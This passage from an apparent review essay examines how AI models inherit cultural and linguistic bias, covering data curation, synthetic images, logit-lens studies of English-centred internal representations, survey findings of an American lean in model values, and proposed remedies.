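Sarridis and colleagues put more emphasis on careful selection. Models trained on a curated collection of about two billion pairs averaged 79 per cent, against 54 per cent for an unfiltered collection of similar size. They attribute the difference to curation alone, but that claim is too strong because these averages also cover models of different designs. Training on a filtered billion-pair version of the collection in the previous paragraph gave 62 per cent, the same as training on the unfiltered version, although the filtered version gave much better results on ImageNet.

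More capable models can even be more biased. Ghate and Slaughter (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, studied 131 CLIP models and found that those that did better on ordinary tasks often had stronger social biases. They suggest that training for performance amplifies bias. Huh and colleagues could reply that, as they predict, a model that learns its data better also learns the data's biases better. Deciding between these explanations would require training models of several sizes on the same dataset and comparing each model's associations with those in the data. Comparisons of existing models mostly measure how biased the models are without measuring how much their bias exceeds that of their data.

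### Pictures made by models

If photographs of something are scarce, a developer can have an image generator make more. *PolyGen* (2026) describes training on entirely artificial pairs of pictures and captions. Its developers first generated 100 million captions, then used a rule to stop common concepts from dominating:

chance of keeping a concept = 30 / number of captions that contain it

If a concept has 30 captions or fewer, all of them are kept, while each caption for a concept with 3,000 has a 1 in 100 chance of being kept. After removing duplicates and applying this rule, the developers had 13.1 million captions left. The method can make the number of captions per concept less uneven without requiring more photographs.

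Artificial data doesn't remove the need for many examples. Udandarao and colleagues also examined models trained on 30 million artificial pairs, and found the same relation between accuracy and the logarithm of the number of examples. The generator must also be able to draw the rare thing. In their tests, versions of Stable Diffusion drew the wrong bird when asked for a chuck-will's-widow and could not draw an ocarina, a small wind instrument. Today's generators are much better, but when a developer needs artificial pictures of something because real ones are scarce, the generator has also had few real ones to learn from.

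Artificial pictures can also repeat a skew in associations. Suppose a generator is trained on the collection in which half of the second region's weddings are white. If it reflects its data exactly, as Huh and colleagues predict for large models, half of the next million weddings it draws for that region will be white. The developer could ask for four red weddings for every white one, but would first have to know that this is the right proportion.

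That knowledge has to come from outside the collection. The developer could pick 200 weddings at random from the second region's marriage register and ask each couple what colour they wore. If the answers matched the true share, the estimate for white weddings would be 20 per cent, give or take about 6 percentage points. A billion photographs from the skewed collection would give an estimate of 50 per cent, with almost no margin of error.

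## Can a shared representation still favour one viewpoint?

After correcting the count of white and red weddings, a developer still has to consider how the model represents the guests. Chinese has different words for a father's elder brother, a father's younger brother and a mother's brother, but in English all three are "uncle". A model that learns from wedding photographs and speeches in both languages may represent them all in one shared space, which could preserve the distinctions of both languages or be organised around the English word. Either way, the photograph, the Chinese word and the English word could have similar representations, so their similarity doesn't show which language's categories the model uses.

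### Reading the middle of a model

The last layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, which the model compares with an output list for every token in its vocabulary. The better the match, the more probable the token. As *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) explains, the lists in earlier layers have the same length, so researchers can make the comparison early and see which token the model would produce if it stopped there. This method is known as the logit lens:

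probability of a token = e^(inner product of its output list and the current list) / sum of the same quantity for all tokens

Suppose the current list is (3, 1), and the output lists for "write" and its Chinese equivalent are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its inner products with these are 3 and 1, so if these were the only tokens, "write" would have a probability of 0.88. If a later layer changed the current list to (1, 4), the Chinese word's probability would be 0.95.

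A model's shared representation can favour the language that dominates its training data. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3, which Meta trained mostly on English, the openings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages. After layer 17 and until around layer 31, near the end, the model's internal states were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, English text passed through states closer to Chinese. BLOOM, whose training languages were more balanced, had no clear dominant language in its middle layers. In all three models, the representations of a sentence and its translation were more alike than those of two unrelated sentences, so a shared space doesn't need one dominant language.

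Wu and colleagues call this space a "semantic hub", after a theory that one region of the human brain combines information from different senses. They found signs of it for other inputs too. When a model had just read a comma in a list of numbers in computer code, its middle-layer representation was close to that of the word "and". When they showed the image-and-language model LLaVA plain red, green, blue or black pictures, the nearest word in its whole vocabulary was the right colour name up to about a fifth of the time. In SALMONN, a model for sound and text, recordings were closer to their own labels, such as "duck quacking", than to other labels.

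Developers have usually made models that process pictures and sound by starting from a language model, which builds in the role of English. It would be more surprising if the shared representation in such a model were organised by sound.

### Changing what the model has computed

A pattern in the middle layers might have no effect on the output, so Wu and colleagues also tested what happened when they altered the model's internal states. While a model was completing "4=1+", they shifted its state in the direction from the word "three" to the word "two". At the best setting, the model wrote "2+1" instead of "3" more than 90 per cent of the time, which kept the equation correct.

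Researchers showed the model an image with two colours and replaced its internal states for one of them with the output list of an English word for a third colour. When the replacement began at the best layer, the model named the new colour and the unaltered one in more than 80 per cent of 48 trials. They also played animal sounds to the model, and adding the English name of a different animal to its states changed how likely it was to say that the animal it heard was a mammal.

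These experiments show that the later layers can use English words in place of what came from a picture or a recording, but not that the model normally converts pictures into English words.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, steered four models towards topics such as animals while the models wrote in Dutch, French, German or Mandarin. Steering generally worked better with internal states taken from English sentences than with states from the language the model was writing in. If the representation were neutral between languages, the source language should make little difference.

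They also used the logit lens to check how often a word's English equivalent appeared in earlier layers before the model produced the word. For Mandarin, the figure was 71 per cent in Gemma 2, which had learned mainly from English, and 41 per cent in Aya 23, which had learned from 23 languages. English equivalents appeared more often for nouns and verbs than for words such as "the" and "of". However, *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) found in translation experiments that states from English seemed to steer some models less than states from other languages did. This suggests that English may carry meaning more neutrally in these models, so researchers don't yet agree on its special role.

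### Is the English in the model or in the lens?

The logit lens always outputs tokens, even if the state corresponds to no particular word. For pieces of an image, it often returns only punctuation or parts of words. *LatentLens* (2026) shows that many of these states can be read by comparing them with the states of words in context instead. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), the lens read some pieces of images as commas or "a", then as "bench" and "refrigerator" after the researchers removed a component that came from the structure of text. States can also be read as pictures. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) used a multimodal model's own image generator to draw the states of words. Even if the lens reads a state as "uncle", the thousands of numbers in that state may still record which side of the family he is on.

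In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) read the same internal states in several ways. With the plain logit lens, they found a lot of English. They found more of the task's language with a "tuned" lens, which first learns to convert each layer's states to the last layer's format. They also found more of it with a method that groups states by the language of the texts that produced them, then matches each new state to the group it fits best. Part of the apparent English therefore comes from the method. Nobody independently knows a model's true internal language, so we can't tell from this comparison which method is right.

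Training models from scratch gives researchers more control. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on five languages and varied the share of English from 90 to 20 per cent. They broke the models' computations down into "features", patterns that become active for particular kinds of input, and measured how evenly each feature was active across the languages:

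score = −Σ p × ln p / ln 5

where p is the share of the feature's activity in each language. A feature active in one language scores 0, one active equally in two scores 0.43, and one active equally in all five scores 1. In the twelve-layer models, scores were low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again at the end, whatever the share of English. A model trained on French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English at all, had the same pattern.

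Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports similar findings for a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When researchers asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active. It shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. The model's output still favoured English, because the shared features for "large" often had a stronger direct effect on the English word than on the French or Chinese word.

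The evidence for a shared space is stronger than the evidence that models work in English, but a shared space isn't necessarily neutral. A feature that was equally active for every uncle in all five languages would score 1 even if the model didn't represent the distinctions Chinese speakers make between uncles. Equal amounts of data don't guarantee equal treatment either. Although Harrasse and colleagues balanced the vocabulary, their models often received Arabic words in small fragments, which the first layers had to reassemble.

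### Whose answers do the models give?

A model could pass every sentence through English and still report Chinese opinions correctly, so its judgements need a separate test. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two surveys to ten American and ten Chinese models. One covered moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. The other used 19 questions from the World Values Survey, in which people in many countries judge whether actions such as divorce can be justified. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of people in China and the United States, about 500 per country for the first survey and more than 2,300 per country for the second.

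All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey, their similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of answers. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. Asking in a participant's own language raised the similarity to that participant by about 0.04, and telling the model that it had the participant's nationality had about the same effect.

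On the moral questionnaire, even the Chinese participants' average answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of other individual Chinese participants. Closeness to Americans is therefore not unique to models, but it was much greater in all 20 models. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and some refused to answer questions on subjects such as abortion, so the result may not hold for today's models.

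*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) also finds a Western lean but attributes it largely to the survey method, in which researchers typically ask a model ten questions in English and convert its answers into a position on a two-dimensional map. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) cites evidence that rewording the questions or answer options can change a model's responses. These are good reasons to distrust a model's exact position on such a map, but they explain less of Haslett and colleagues' result, since the lean remained when those researchers asked the questions in Chinese.

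### What pictures change

A model with a settled estimate of what people in a country value should give the same answer whether the options are sentences or pictures. In *ValueGround*, Wang, Leiter and colleagues (2026) tested this with 224 questions from the World Values Survey across 13 countries. For a question about whether having children is a duty to society, for example, they replaced "agree" and "disagree" with two generated pictures of the same scene that differed mainly in the detail that distinguished the two answers. Six models had to choose the option closer to each country's average answer.

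Average accuracy fell from 72.8 per cent with written options to 62.6 per cent with pictures. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the models lost nearly half of their advantage over chance. Accuracy was still lower with pictures, at 64.9 per cent against 72.6 with text, on questions where a model could match both pictures to the right options, so it did not fall only because the pictures were hard to understand. The models were also more accurate for some countries than others, at 68.8 per cent for the United States and 58.1 for Mexico. The judgements failed the invariance test as well as the accuracy test, although a picture can only partly express an abstract opinion.

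Pictures can also introduce a bias. Howard, Su and Fraser (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, showed models images of the same person in different surroundings, such as a church, a mosque or a richer or poorer setting, and asked what that person valued. They compared how the models' answers differed between settings with how real groups differed in surveys. Several models gave the opposite relation between income and respect for authority to the one in the surveys, and the error was larger when the image was included. The models' judgements about religion and income depended strongly on the picture, while those about nationality depended mostly on text.

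Even when the survey averages are right, they don't make such guesses about individuals reliable, because a person in a church may be there to repair the roof. One model, Gemma 4 31B, refused to answer in more than 90 per cent of cases, which seems better than guessing.

### Training data or later tuning?

Developers first train a language model on a large collection of text, then tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Either stage could produce an American lean. The first is a plausible cause because English makes up about half of the text on the web. But if the mix of languages determined the lean, models that learned from much more Chinese or Arabic should lean differently. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* found no such pattern in three Chinese Qwen2.5 models, and AceGPT, a model adapted to Arabic, did not move towards Arab values.

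Haslett and colleagues suspect that tuning plays an important part. Developers commonly train models to be harmless, and on the moral questionnaire both Americans and models rated care for others highest, while Chinese participants gave it only average ratings. This explanation fits the questionnaire results better than the models' answers about casual sex. Howard and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Santurkar and colleagues that models tuned on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, well-educated Americans with high incomes. According to *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025), developers' norms also enter through the training data they select and the rules that block harmful answers.

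Researchers can't easily separate the effects of each training stage in finished models, partly because developers train some models on the answers of others. A Chinese model trained on an American model's answers could pick up the effects of American tuning through its training data. A cleaner experiment would give the same survey to one model before and after tuning, then tune copies of it on the preferences of people in different countries.

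Tuning could change a model's opinions without changing the language its middle layers rely on. Bayazit and colleagues expected instruction tuning to make the internal states more English-like, but found little systematic shift. Relying on English internally and favouring American opinions are separate problems, and correcting one may not correct the other.

### Where one right answer exists

Some differences between models and people are errors. *WorldView-Bench* (2025) cites a study in which models' error rate when recalling facts about countries was 1.5 times as high for sub-Saharan Africa as for North America. A country's population doesn't depend on who asks, so a model should give everyone the same figure. Sometimes a model contains the right answer but fails to produce it. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) found this when testing 18 open models' knowledge of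 myths, which suggests that better data won't fix every error.

Moral realists think there is an objectively right answer to whether divorce is justifiable, while relativists think the answer depends on the society or person. A survey can show what share of people in a country accept divorce, but it can't settle that dispute. A model can be right or wrong about the share. But if it agreed with Americans about divorce itself, it would not be mistaken merely because most Chinese people disagreed, and switching sides would not make it right. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) accordingly discusses a model's knowledge about cultures separately from the values it expresses.

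Classifications are somewhere in between. "Uncle" is accurate for a mother's brother, and so is the narrower Chinese word. The Chinese word has one clear advantage, since anyone who knows that it applies can infer that "uncle" does too, but not the reverse. Other classifications group the same things in different ways. A botanist groups tomatoes with grapes because both are fruits, while a cook groups them with onions, and neither grouping can replace the other.

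Word choice can also favour a viewpoint without saying anything false. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) cites a finding that models use "traditional" disproportionately often when describing non-Western cultures. A model might call a red wedding "a traditional wedding" and a white one just "a wedding". Both descriptions are true, but together they imply that the white one is the norm.

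### One balanced model or several viewpoints?

One remedy is a single model with balanced data and tuning. Its main advantage is that knowledge can carry over between languages. Anthropic suggests that Claude can learn something in one language and use it in another, so a fact that appears only in Chinese text could improve an answer in English. A single model also makes contradictions easier to find, because evidence from different places ends up in the same system. The case for a single model is strong for questions about populations, casting dates and the laws of motion.

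For values, somebody has to decide what balance means. Suppose people in three countries, with populations of 1.4 billion, 300 million and 5 million, rate divorce 3, 7 and 9 out of 10 on average. The balanced rating is 6.3 if each country counts equally and 3.7 if each person does. Neither average shows whether divorce is right, and hardly anyone in the three countries may hold the opinion it represents. Presenting either one as the neutral answer would hide both the disagreement and the choice of weights.

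The other remedy is to use several models, each with a stated viewpoint. People could then compare their answers and take each model's viewpoint into account, much as several listeners can locate a storm if they know each other's positions. Donna Haraway's idea of situated knowledge supports this approach. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* proposes a version in which AI agents representing different cultures debate a question.

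Telling a model that it belongs to a group doesn't give it that group's viewpoint. When Haslett and colleagues told models that they were Chinese, the models still answered more like Americans. Several agents built on one model would also share most of its errors, so if they debated each other, their views could look more varied than they were. Separate models trained on separate data would be more independent, but some languages, such as Maori, may not have enough recordings and text to train a good model.

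National labels are also crude. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India about answers to everyday requests. Responses varied widely within every country, but the overall mix of responses was quite similar across countries. A "French model" might therefore misrepresent many French people, and one labelled by religion or politics might represent them better.

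Separate viewpoints are also a poor way to handle facts. If one model gives the wrong year for a church bell, calling this a local perspective leaves the mistake uncorrected. A single model could instead give one answer about the bell and several about divorce, listing who holds each view and how common it is. This seems better than either remedy alone, provided the people whose views the model describes can check the descriptions and have them corrected.
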